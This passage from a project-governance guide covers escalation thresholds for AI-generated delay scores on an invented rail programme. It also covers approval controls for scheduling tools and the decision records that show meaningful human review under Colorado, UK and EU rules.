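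The act covers only the US defence department's major programmes, but other projects can use it as an example of a threshold with a recipient, a deadline and a consequence set in advance.

### Four triggers for a model's output

A model's output can justify escalation for four separate reasons, and a single threshold would miss some of them. The table gives example thresholds for the station programme, with times and figures chosen for an invented company.

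| Trigger | Condition | Who hears, and how soon | What stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the decision | The choice exceeds a tolerance or the programme director's authority. | The sponsor, before anyone commits money | The commitment |
| The score | The probability of lateness is above 40%. | The programme director, within two working days | Any step at that station that would be costly to undo, for up to ten working days |
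| Doubt about the output | Data are missing, the station falls outside the limitations statement, or the use owner's own estimate differs from the score by more than 30 points. | The head of analysis, the same day, and the programme director before she signs the month's list | Use of that score |
| Falling performance | Results are much worse than the test predicts. | The head of analysis at once, and everyone who receives scores within one working day | Use of all scores from that version |

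The size of a decision affects whether it needs to be escalated, however good the model is. If a contingency forecast leads the programme director to ask for a £4 million reserve but she can approve only £2 million, the sponsor decides, even if everyone agrees with the forecast.

A threshold on the score can't replace the third trigger, because a doubtful score may be low. If somebody runs the model on an underground station by mistake and it returns 15%, the score alone would alert nobody because it is far below the 40% threshold.

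Disagreement with a score needs its own escalation trigger, because the use owner should override a score only when she can name a fact that the model lacks. If she thinks a station scored at 15% is really at 60% but can't name such a fact, she shouldn't change the score, but she can escalate it. The head of analysis then checks whether the inputs are right, and the programme director sees both figures before choosing the month's reviews.

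Each pause needs a time limit, because waiting for a decision may itself make a station late. In the example, the director has ten working days to decide whether to review a high-scoring station before a step such as signing its main building contract. If she hasn't decided by then, the question goes to the sponsor. Work that is easy to reverse continues during the pause.

### The score at which a review pays for itself

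The 40% in the table comes from a calculation weather forecasters call the cost-loss rule. Suppose a full review costs £40,000, including the station staff's time. The review prevents a loss of £200,000 if the station would otherwise have finished late, and prevents nothing if it would have finished on time anyway.

With a probability *p* of lateness, the expected saving is *p* × £200,000. The review is worth its cost when that saving exceeds £40,000:

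*p* > £40,000 ÷ £200,000 = 20%

So the team should escalate when the probability of lateness exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it would avert. This assumes a review always works. If it works for only half the stations that would have been late, the average loss averted on such a station falls to £100,000, and the threshold doubles to 40%.

It is easy to use the total loss in this calculation instead of the part a review can prevent. A late station might cost the company £500,000, but if even a successful review can save only £200,000 of that, using the larger figure would set the threshold too low, at 8%, and send reviewers to far too many stations.

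Using one threshold for every station is also a compromise. At a large city station, a successful review might save £800,000, so with the same even chance of success, the threshold would be 10%. A score of 30% there would justify a review more strongly than a score of 50% at an ordinary station, because the expected gain after the cost of the review would be £80,000 rather than £10,000.

The least certain input is how often reviews work. If they work between 40% and 60% of the time, the threshold for an ordinary station is somewhere from 50% down to 33%. A comparison group would narrow that range. Until the programme has one, the sponsor should treat 40% as a reasoned guess and agree to it in writing.

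The rule also needs real probabilities. If a vendor's product rates stations from 1 to 100 on a "risk index", a rating of 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of lateness. Somebody has to work out from finished projects how often stations with that rating were late. The rule compares only money, so a danger to passengers or workers should go to the person responsible for safety whatever the score.

### More flags than reviewers

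A threshold that makes sense for one station can produce too many cases across a programme. Suppose the company's next programme has 60 stations, all of which the model can score, and 24 of them (40%) would finish late without help. If version 3 of the model performs as it did on finished projects, it will flag three-quarters of those 24 and a third of the other 36, giving 18 correct flags and 12 false ones.

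Reviewing all 30 flagged stations would cost £1.2 million, and the programme has enough reviewers for only 12. If it picked 12 of them at random, it would expect to reach about seven late ones. Picking the 12 with the highest scores would be slightly better. In the test, a fifth of the upgrades scored 90%, and seven in ten of those were late. The same share here would be 12 of the 60 stations, and reviewing them would reach about eight late ones.

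The other 18 flagged stations would score 50%, and nine or ten of them would be late. Another six late stations would have no flag. About 16 of the 24 late stations would therefore go without a review, although the programme's documents require everything above 40% to go to the director. In practice, the threshold for a review has risen to somewhere between 50% and 90%. The managers of those 18 stations need to know this, because once they hear that their stations have been flagged, they may reasonably wait for a review that won't happen.

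The sponsor can work out whether to pay for more reviewers. Eighteen extra reviews at £40,000 per station would cost £720,000. With an even chance of lateness and an even chance that each review works, they would avert an expected £900,000, for a gain of £180,000. If scarce reviewers charge £50,000 per station, the gain disappears. The programme office might then do better with a cheaper option, such as an hour's phone call with each of the 18 managers.

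Lowering the threshold to 20% would also flag the stations that score 30%, bringing the total to 48 flags. The programme would catch about 23 of the 24 late stations, but 25 of the flags would be false, and it would need four times as many reviewers as it has. A director who is optimistic about how well reviews work can easily set a threshold that produces more flags than the reviewers can handle.

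Monthly scoring adds to the problem because a station that scores 50% in March will often score 50% again in April, so the director would receive mostly the same names every month. The office should escalate a station when it first crosses the threshold, and again only if its score rises or something else changes.

### When poor results should stop the scores

The fourth trigger has to separate a failing model from bad luck. In the test, 60% of the flagged upgrades finished late. If that rate still holds, there is about a 1.2% chance that two or fewer of the next ten flagged upgrades will finish late. A result that unlikely is a good reason to stop using the scores until somebody finds out what has changed.

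A stricter limit of three late stations in ten would stop too many sound models. Even with a sound model, three or fewer stations in ten would be late about 5.5% of the time by chance. Over ten separate groups of ten stations, a sound model would fail at least once about 43% of the time, compared with 12% for a limit of two.

Because the trigger is set to avoid false alarms, it misses many real failures. Suppose the model has become useless, so that its flagged stations are late no more often than the programme's average of 40%. The chance of seeing two or fewer late stations in ten is then only about 17%. A model that hasn't set off the trigger may still be worthless, so the programme needs the regular retests on finished projects.

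The programme also needs a check on low scores, because its use owner considers missing a late station the worst mistake. If stations that score 15% really have a 15% risk of finishing late, five or more in a group of ten would finish late about 1% of the time.

These figures hold only for stations where nobody acted on the score, because a review that prevents a delay makes a correct warning look wrong. If reviewers visit all ten flagged stations and prevent half the delays, the expected share of late finishes falls from 60% to 30%, and the chance of two or fewer late stations rises to 38%.

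The head of analysis could count only the flagged stations that had no review, but they aren't typical of flagged stations. If the office reviews the highest scores first, the rest will mostly have scored 50%. At that rate, there is a 5.5% chance that two or fewer stations in ten will be late, so the limit would have to be one or fewer, which has a chance of about 1%. She has to recalculate the limit for whichever group she can fairly count, though a silent run gives cleaner results.

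These sums also treat each station's result as independent. A mild winter might help every station finish on time and make the model appear inaccurate even if its design is sound, so the trigger should lead to an investigation before anyone rebuilds the model. The Federal Reserve suggests that banks plan in advance how they will respond to problems. One of its options is an overlay, an adjustment on top of a model's output. If the investigation found that only sites with utility works were going wrong, the office might temporarily add 20 points to their scores.

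The number of flags can give a quicker warning than late finishes. If the model normally flags about 30 stations and suddenly flags 45, something has probably changed in the programme or in its data, and the head of analysis can check that within days.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

People who favour fixed limits distrust anyone who has a reason not to escalate. On the West Coast franchise, officials felt inhibited about raising serious risks with senior colleagues. A fixed limit makes it easier to raise them, because an analyst who reports a score of 50% is following a rule rather than accusing anyone. Similarly, McCurdy expected the prospect of a hostile public reaction to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016).

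The history of that act is also the best evidence against fixed limits. At first, officials measured cost growth only against the current baseline, which they could revise. A programme with an original unit cost of $100 million could reach $114 million and stay just under the 15% limit. If the department then made $114 million the new baseline, the next breach would come only at about $131 million. The Department of Defense acknowledges that Congress changed the law in 2006 to prevent this re-baselining. The change added a limit of 30% over the original baseline, which the same programme would breach at $130 million however often the department revised its baseline. The new rule put eleven more programmes in breach.

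Managers found other ways to stay below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service cites a media report that a Marine Corps helicopter programme cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58, and that its manager said this was to avoid a critical breach. Totals can also hide problems. The estimated costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by 22.9% and 24.0%, but the programme as a whole had not breached its limits. A rail company that set a limit only on the total cost of all 60 stations could similarly miss an overrun at one of them.

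Fixed limits can also trigger escalation in the wrong cases. The defence department almost halved an order for small bombs because it expected to need fewer. Each bomb became slightly cheaper to buy, but the fixed development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the unit cost rose by 17% and the programme was in significant breach.

Another complaint is that the warning comes too late. Senator John Tower compared the original proposal to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". In 2016, up to 255 days could pass between a manager's first reasonable suspicion of a critical breach and the secretary's certification. The department replied that early signs can be premature and that it needs time to bring costs down. A score-based trigger avoids some of this delay because it responds to a forecast.

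It is hard to tell whether the limits have controlled costs. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports that breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years starting in 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade starting in 2012. But the service's 2016 study found that few analysts gave the act the credit, and that a breach did not usually end a programme. The fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* calls the law reactive and objects that the secretary can reinstate programmes however large their overruns. Defense Daily's *GAO* reports that Sentinel, a nuclear missile programme, was still restructuring in 2026 after its critical breach.

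NISTA's ratings are the main example of an alternative to numerical thresholds. NISTA tells reviewers that a rating is "not a calculation". Reviewers may score a project's parts informally, but a project with many excellent parts can still get a poor rating if they don't fit together. No single limit would detect that problem. Without a numerical threshold, it is also harder to avoid escalation by keeping a figure just below the limit.

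Judgement also has weaknesses. Reviewers know that a red rating should halt the project, and NISTA has to remind them not to let the recommended action affect the rating. Outside reviewers gave the West Coast project a green rating less than three months before the department cancelled the competition.

Fixed limits are especially prone to alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to warnings that are often false. With the threshold at 40%, two in five station flags are false, and at 20% more than half are. A director who has sent reviewers to several healthy stations in a row may not look closely at the next flag. Having someone filter the flags would reduce false alarms, but that person could also suppress a correct one.

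It is probably better to fix which cases must be escalated and let staff add others. Every station that scores over 40% would have to go to the director, and anyone with a concern could also send her a station that scored less. She could still decide not to review a station over the limit. The sponsor would reassess the threshold every quarter, using the number of flags, how many were false and how many stations went without a review. Any change would apply only to future cases.

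The programme office can also look for signs of gaming. If eight stations forecast cost overruns of 9%, just inside a 10% tolerance, and none forecasts 11%, somebody should check how the managers arrived at those figures. The office should also measure drift against both the original baseline and the current one, for the same reason Congress did.

### Tools that change the plan themselves

So far a person has always decided whether to act on the output, but some software can change a schedule or reassign work on its own. Suppose steel will reach one station late, and a tool responds by moving the platform work back two weeks and sending the crew to another site. By the time the programme director reads the notification, the crew has left and the station has lost its crane booking. Reversing the change might cost more than living with it, so the threshold has to require approval before the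 software acts.

Change control already gives project governance a suitable procedure. Under the UK government's standard, a team should define who can authorise changes, record each request, assess its effect on the plan and the business case, and prepare an implementation plan before seeking authorisation. Related changes should go through together. The standard doesn't mention software that acts on its own, but a tool's proposal can go through the same steps as a manager's. The tool in the example would have to submit the platform work, the crew's move and the crane booking as one request.

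The level of approval could depend on what the tool wants to do.

| Proposed action | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Moving a task within its spare time, with no effect on people, contracts or other tasks | The station manager, in advance, for all changes of this kind up to a set limit |
| Moving a date within the station's tolerance | The station manager, each time |
| Changing the project baseline, or taking the station past its tolerance | Whoever has authority to approve that change, each time |
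| Reassigning a named person | That person's manager, each time, once the company has taken legal advice on using the tool |

The limit on small changes has to apply to their total. Ten schedule changes of three days each can add up to 30 days, which exceeds a four-week tolerance even though each change looks minor. The office should therefore measure total drift from the approved baseline with a check that runs outside the tool. If the tool classifies which changes are small, an error in its reasoning could bypass the threshold.

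Access rights are the safest way to enforce approval. The tool can write to a draft schedule, but only an authorised person can copy a change into the live one. An instruction to "ask before making major changes" is weaker, because it relies on the tool to interpret it correctly every time. The approver should see the exact dates, people and costs involved, and any later change to the draft should cancel the approval. If the approver doesn't reply, the request should expire instead of taking effect.

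Approvals also take time. If the tool proposes 40 changes a day and the station manager spends 90 seconds on each, approvals take him an hour a day. He may start approving changes unread, and the tool would then control the schedule even though he is recorded as approving every change. The company could widen the standing approval for trivial moves or limit how many changes the tool proposes. If the tool starts to perform badly, the model owner should first remove its access to the live schedule and then review its recent changes, including those that station managers approved.

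## What record shows that a person made the decision

If a station manager signs off on 40 schedule changes a day without reading them, an auditor checking the file a year later can't tell those approvals from ones he thought about. Some people find this acceptable because the signature establishes who is accountable for each change, and no document can show what he was thinking. Others want the record to contain enough detail for an outsider to check whether he used any judgement. Lawmakers have had to define judgement, though mostly for decisions about individual people.

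### Colorado's test for a reviewer

The Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person whom the business designates and who has authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it, but this need not include the source code.

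This review happens after the decision, at the request of someone who lost out. Suppose a tool ranks an engineer too low for promotion and he complains. If the reviewer only reopens the ranking and confirms that he is near the bottom, she has looked at no primary evidence. She should read his appraisals and some of the work they describe.

Compliance with the rule against defaulting to the output is harder to prove. A reviewer who reads everything and agrees with the ranking reaches the same result as one who accepts it without reading anything, so the result alone can't show whether the reviewer read the material.

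### What the UK Act requires

Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. If such a decision uses personal data and has no meaningful human involvement, it counts as solely automated. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. These safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026 (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). They do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, even if the AI materially influenced the result.

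The Act lets organisations use AI to make many decisions with significant effects on individuals without human involvement, provided they supply the safeguards. APM therefore overstates the Act when it describes meaningful human involvement in such decisions as a "statutory duty". The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as health records, and for organisations that rely on one particular legal basis for using the data. Section 80 does not specify what a sign-off must document.

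APM is still right about the practical danger. If a manager only signs what a tool recommends, the company has probably made a solely automated decision without knowing it, and it owes the employee safeguards it hasn't provided.

Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined. Section 80 tells people to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations that say which cases count. For now the fullest account is a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator. The person involved should:

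- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. There is no meaningful involvement when an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift and nobody reviews the result.

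The ICO also says organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved. This advice is closer to what APM describes than anything in section 80, but it comes from a consultation draft. The ICO plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code, according to its page on *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In mid-November, its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that accompanies the guidance mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

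A record also needs to show when the review took place. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, identifies two legal roles for human review. It helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. A manager who looks at the engineer's case only after he complains may fulfil the second role, but her review can't change whether the company's decision in March was solely automated.

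Public authorities also have a duty, whether or not personal data is involved, to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. English courts have applied this test since a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside. They leave most of the choice of steps to the authority, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include asking whether the system is suitable and reliable.

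No court has to accept that argument. If one did, a minister who used a model when exercising a legal power over a rail scheme would need evidence in the file about the model as well as the scheme.

### Logs and oversight in the EU

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for that bias as split asymmetrically between suppliers and users. Awareness of the bias is difficult to document, since a training certificate shows only that somebody attended a course.

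*Article 26*, in the Commission's text, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

A log can show that a tool ranked 30 engineers at 09:14, and perhaps that a manager opened the ranking at 09:20. Neither the log nor an organization chart would show why she agreed with it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the evidence of oversight is the named reviewer, their authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

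In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, although APM's page still gives their start date as August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and the evaluation of employees, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

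The legislators also clarified that AI is not a safety component if it is used only for efficiency, automation or performance and has no bearing on safety. A tool whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, regardless of how its supplier describes it.

EU data protection law already applies and is stricter than the UK's new version. In October the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. A project's scheduling tool could do something similar on a small scale if it dropped agency workers from the rota whenever their ratings fell.

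The table applies the three acts to decisions a project might take. It assumes that the company operates in the place concerned.

| Project decision | Colorado's act | UK Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing stations to review, ranking proposals or setting a reserve | No | No | Not normally, unless the tool's failure would endanger safety |
| Ranking engineers for promotion | Yes, with human review on request after a refusal | Safeguards apply if nobody is meaningfully involved | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
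| Dropping agency workers from the rota for low ratings | Possibly, depending on the employment relationship | Probably, since they lose income and no person decides | Probably, from 2 December 2027 |

The station scores could move out of the first row if the company used them to set station managers' bonuses. The company would then be making decisions about named people, and both the UK and Colorado tests could become relevant.

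For most project decisions, the team can choose what to write down. The Australian Government's *Contestability* guidance sets a useful standard. It tells agencies to make sure somebody can answer questions in a court or tribunal about an action taken by an AI system. A programme director can apply the same standard to audits. She should be able to answer an auditor's questions a year after the decision, using only the file.

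### What to write down

The fields below would let her do that. Each one answers a question that the others can't.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Output as received | What exactly did the team get from the model, before anyone reran or edited it? |
| Model version | Which model produced the output, and had anyone tested that version? |
| Inputs and coverage | What data went in, how old were they, and did the model's training data include projects like this one? |
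| Limits that applied | Which known weaknesses were relevant to this case? |
| Reviewer's first view | What did she think before she saw the output? |
| Evidence consulted | What did she read, and whom did she ask? |
| Decision | What did the decision owner choose, and what did she give up? |
| Reason | Which facts justified the choice? |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why? |
| Threshold crossed | Did an escalation rule apply, and who heard about it? |
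| Decision owner | Who had the authority, and when did she use it? |
| Later outcome | What happened, and did anyone's action change it? |

The record has to include a saved copy of the output. If the analyst reruns the model a year later, the progress reports may have changed and the vendor may have replaced the software, so the new score could differ from the one the team used. The limits field should refer to the limitations statement as it stood on the day of the decision, which means keeping old versions too.

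The reviewer's first view, recorded before she sees the model's score, is the field people are most likely to skip. It is also the best evidence that she didn't simply copy the model. If she wrote 50% before opening a score of 15%, an auditor can see the difference and check what happened next. If she wrote 20%, her agreement with the score is better evidence of her own judgment than a signature would be. It is uncertain whether judging first makes reviewers more accurate.

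The use owner has time to look closely at 12 stations a month, some near the cut-off for a review and some with low scores. If she knows which are which, she already knows roughly what the model predicted. To keep her first view independent of the model, the head of analysis should send her the 12 names in alphabetical order and release the scores after she has entered her estimates.

The "Evidence consulted" field should name documents and dates. "January progress report, page 4" lets someone else find the same page, but "Reviewed the project file" is too vague to check. The field corresponds to Colorado's requirement for primary evidence, so a summary written by the same model wouldn't be enough.

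The record should have a separate field for dissent, because whoever won the argument usually supplies the reason for the decision. On the West Coast franchise, the lawyers' concern about how officials had set the loans never reached the committee. A dissent field wouldn't have guaranteed that it did, but someone who knew about the letter or email that belonged there would have had to leave the field blank to keep the concern out.

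The last field stays empty for months, and nobody will fill it in unless that is someone's job. The programme office should assign a named person to fill it in when the station finishes.

#### Extra entries for language models

A language model's answer depends on how the question is worded, so the record should include the full prompt, any standing instructions that the company or vendor added and can disclose, the documents supplied and the complete answer. It should also include the exact model name, whether web search was on, and any settings the user could change, such as the one that controls how much answers vary.

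The same question can still produce a different answer the next day. The record should say how many times the team asked and include every answer, so that nobody can keep asking until they get a forecast they like. If the chat tool remembers earlier conversations, the user should turn that memory off before starting, or an auditor won't know what else affected the forecast.

### Two records for one station

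Suppose the programme director approved an assurance review for Ashby Lane, an invented station. A minimal record would be a single line: "AI delay score considered. Review approved. Programme director, 8 February 2027."

The full version covers the same decision.

| Field | Ashby Lane |
|---|---|
| Output as received | 15% probability of finishing more than three months late, from the score file of 1 February |
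| Model version | 2.1, validated 2 November 2026 |
| Inputs and coverage | Progress reports for November, December and January. An ordinary surface station of a type the model covers. |
| Limits that applied | A gas main has to move. The model is known to miss delays at such sites. |
| Reviewer's first view | 50%. The head of the programme office entered this at 10:05 on 2 February and opened the score at 10:20. |
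| Evidence consulted | All three progress reports, and the gas company's letter of 29 January, which moves its work from March to June |
| Decision | Review Ashby Lane this month. Millbrook, which scored 45%, loses its place. |
| Reason | The gas company sent its letter after the last progress report, and the model has no data on utility timetables. Platform work can't start until the main has moved. |
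| Dissent | The station manager expects to make up the time by working nights. |
| Threshold crossed | Doubt about the output, because the two estimates differed by 35 points. The head of analysis checked the inputs on 2 February and found no error. |
| Decision owner | Programme director, 8 February 2027 |
| Later outcome | Finished five weeks late in March 2028. Reviewers had persuaded the gas company to bring its work forward to April. |

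An auditor who has only the bare line learns who signed, when, and that a review took place. She doesn't learn the score, and would probably assume, wrongly, that it was high because the director approved a review after considering it. She also couldn't tell whether anybody noticed the gas main, or that Millbrook was involved.

From the full record, she can see that the director went against a low score because of a specific fact. She can also check much of the record. The gas company should have a copy of its letter, the January report should not mention the change, and the system log should show that the score was opened at 10:20. If the log shows 09:50, the director's first view came after the output and the record is misleading.

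The station finished less than three months late, as the model had predicted, but the review probably helped, so nobody can tell whether 15% was a fair forecast. The director may have signed a page that the programme office wrote for her. To check, the auditor could ask her why she took the place from Millbrook and not from another station. A director who made the choice should be able to answer at least roughly, so if she can't, somebody else probably made it.

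The full record therefore doesn't prove judgement. It gives the auditor claims that she can test, and the bare line gives her almost none.

### How long to keep the record

Colorado's act requires a business to keep its compliance records for at least three years after the decision. These can include version identifiers and change logs. Developers have to keep similar material for three years after creating it. The EU's six-month minimum covers only the system's logs. Section 80 of the UK Act sets no retention period.

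Neither six months nor three years is a suitable retention period for project records, because results arrive so slowly. If the company had kept the Ashby Lane file for only six months, it would have deleted it in August 2027, seven months before the station was finished. Three years would be long enough for that station but not for a tunnel that takes seven years to build.

Counting from the end of the project makes more sense. The rail company could keep each record until a year after the station is finished or three years after the decision, whichever is later. The extra year gives the head of analysis time to use the result in her next test. She should keep the limitations statement and test results for the same period so that people can look up what a record means by "version 2.1". The company should suspend deletion if a dispute starts.

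A vendor may hold the logs and delete them sooner than the company needs. The contract should let the company export them, or the auditor will find a version number without the logs to support it. Records about named people also need a deletion date, since UK and EU data protection law limits how long a company can keep personal data.

### Reasons written after the event

People can write good reasons for a decision they made on instinct, or for one they never really made. If the director fills in the Ashby Lane record in April 2028, she will already know about the gas company and the late finish. She may sincerely remember the letter as the deciding fact even if she first read it that summer.

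The system can lock the record when the director signs, stamp each entry with the time and add later corrections as separate, dated notes, so that nobody can change the original reason to fit the result. In an emergency, a team may have to act first and write the record later the same day, and it should state this in the record.

A lock can't stop someone from making a decision first and inventing a reason afterward. But the reason is still useful if it rests on a fact that others can check. Reviewers can check the gas company's letter whether it changed the director's mind or only confirmed what she already wanted to do. A record that says "on balance, after careful consideration" gives them nothing to check, even if she wrote it before deciding.

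### Reasons written by a language model

A completed record doesn't by itself show that a person made the decision, because a current language model can fill in every field in seconds, including a plausible first view and a thoughtful dissent. Length and fluency used to be weak evidence that somebody had spent time on a decision, but they are no longer evidence of that.

Professionals are already getting into trouble for signing text they did not write. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), an English judge called for a hearing over misleading statements in two letters that a law firm had sent to the court. English (2026), in *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research*, calls the matter an unfortunate case of delegation in which the work was eventually outsourced to an AI system.

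A ban on AI drafting would be difficult to enforce and would waste time. Software should fill in the score, the version, the inputs and any threshold crossed, because it will copy them more accurately than a tired manager. The manager should write her first view and her reason herself, because they are meant to be evidence of what she thought. Two clumsy sentences are enough. If she dictates them and a tool tidies the grammar, the system can keep her original words.

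The programme office could also pick two records a month and ask their authors a few questions without notice. Someone who read the gas company's letter can say what it changed. This takes perhaps ten minutes per record and is a better check on AI-written reasons than software marketed as detecting them.

### Time, and writing for the auditor

Even if software fills in the factual fields, the rest of a full record might take 12 minutes per station, and the use owner has only three hours a month to review the scores.

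If only five stations a month need a full record, writing those records takes an hour, which is still a third of her time. The programme has to give her the extra hour or accept fewer records. It has less room to reduce records of decisions about people, because the ICO expects meaningful human involvement in each one.

Records can also make people more afraid of blame. A director who expects an auditor to read her reasons may ignore her well-founded worry about Ashby Lane and follow the scores, because the scores are easier to defend. Colleagues may stop putting their dissent in writing, and lawyers may advise them to write as little as possible in case of a claim.

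These are real drawbacks, and a longer form would make them worse. The way senior people use the records does most to reduce them. An auditor should ask whether the director gave an honest account of what she knew in February, not whether the station finished on time. The director should also have to give a reason in the record when she follows the score. If a board uses someone's written dissent against him even once, it should expect little written dissent afterwards.

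Keeping a brief record protects people less than it seems to. If Ashby Lane had finished a year late, the director who recorded only the bare line would have had to defend her decision from memory, to colleagues who by then all believed they had warned her.

### A shorter record for small decisions

The station scores are a moderate use, so one record can cover each month's list. February's might read as follows.

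| Entry | February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Scores | Version 2.1, file of 1 February |
| Checked | Progress reports for 12 stations, with first views entered before the scores were released |
| Chosen | Ten reviews. Two are at stations without scores and seven are at the stations with the highest scores. The tenth is at Ashby Lane, which has its own record. |
| Reason for following the other scores | Nothing in the reports contradicted them. |
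| Decision owner | Programme director, 8 February |

This takes about five minutes, because the score file and the first views are already in the system. The later outcomes can go in the same file as each station finishes.

A station should get a full record when somebody overrides its score, when it crosses an escalation threshold other than the routine one for a high score, or when a colleague disagrees with the choice. Any decision about a named person's job or pay should also get one, even if the programme office considers it minor. Each month, the office could also pick one ordinary station at random after the director has signed, and write a full record using only what is already in the file. If the file doesn't contain enough to complete it, the short record is leaving out too much.
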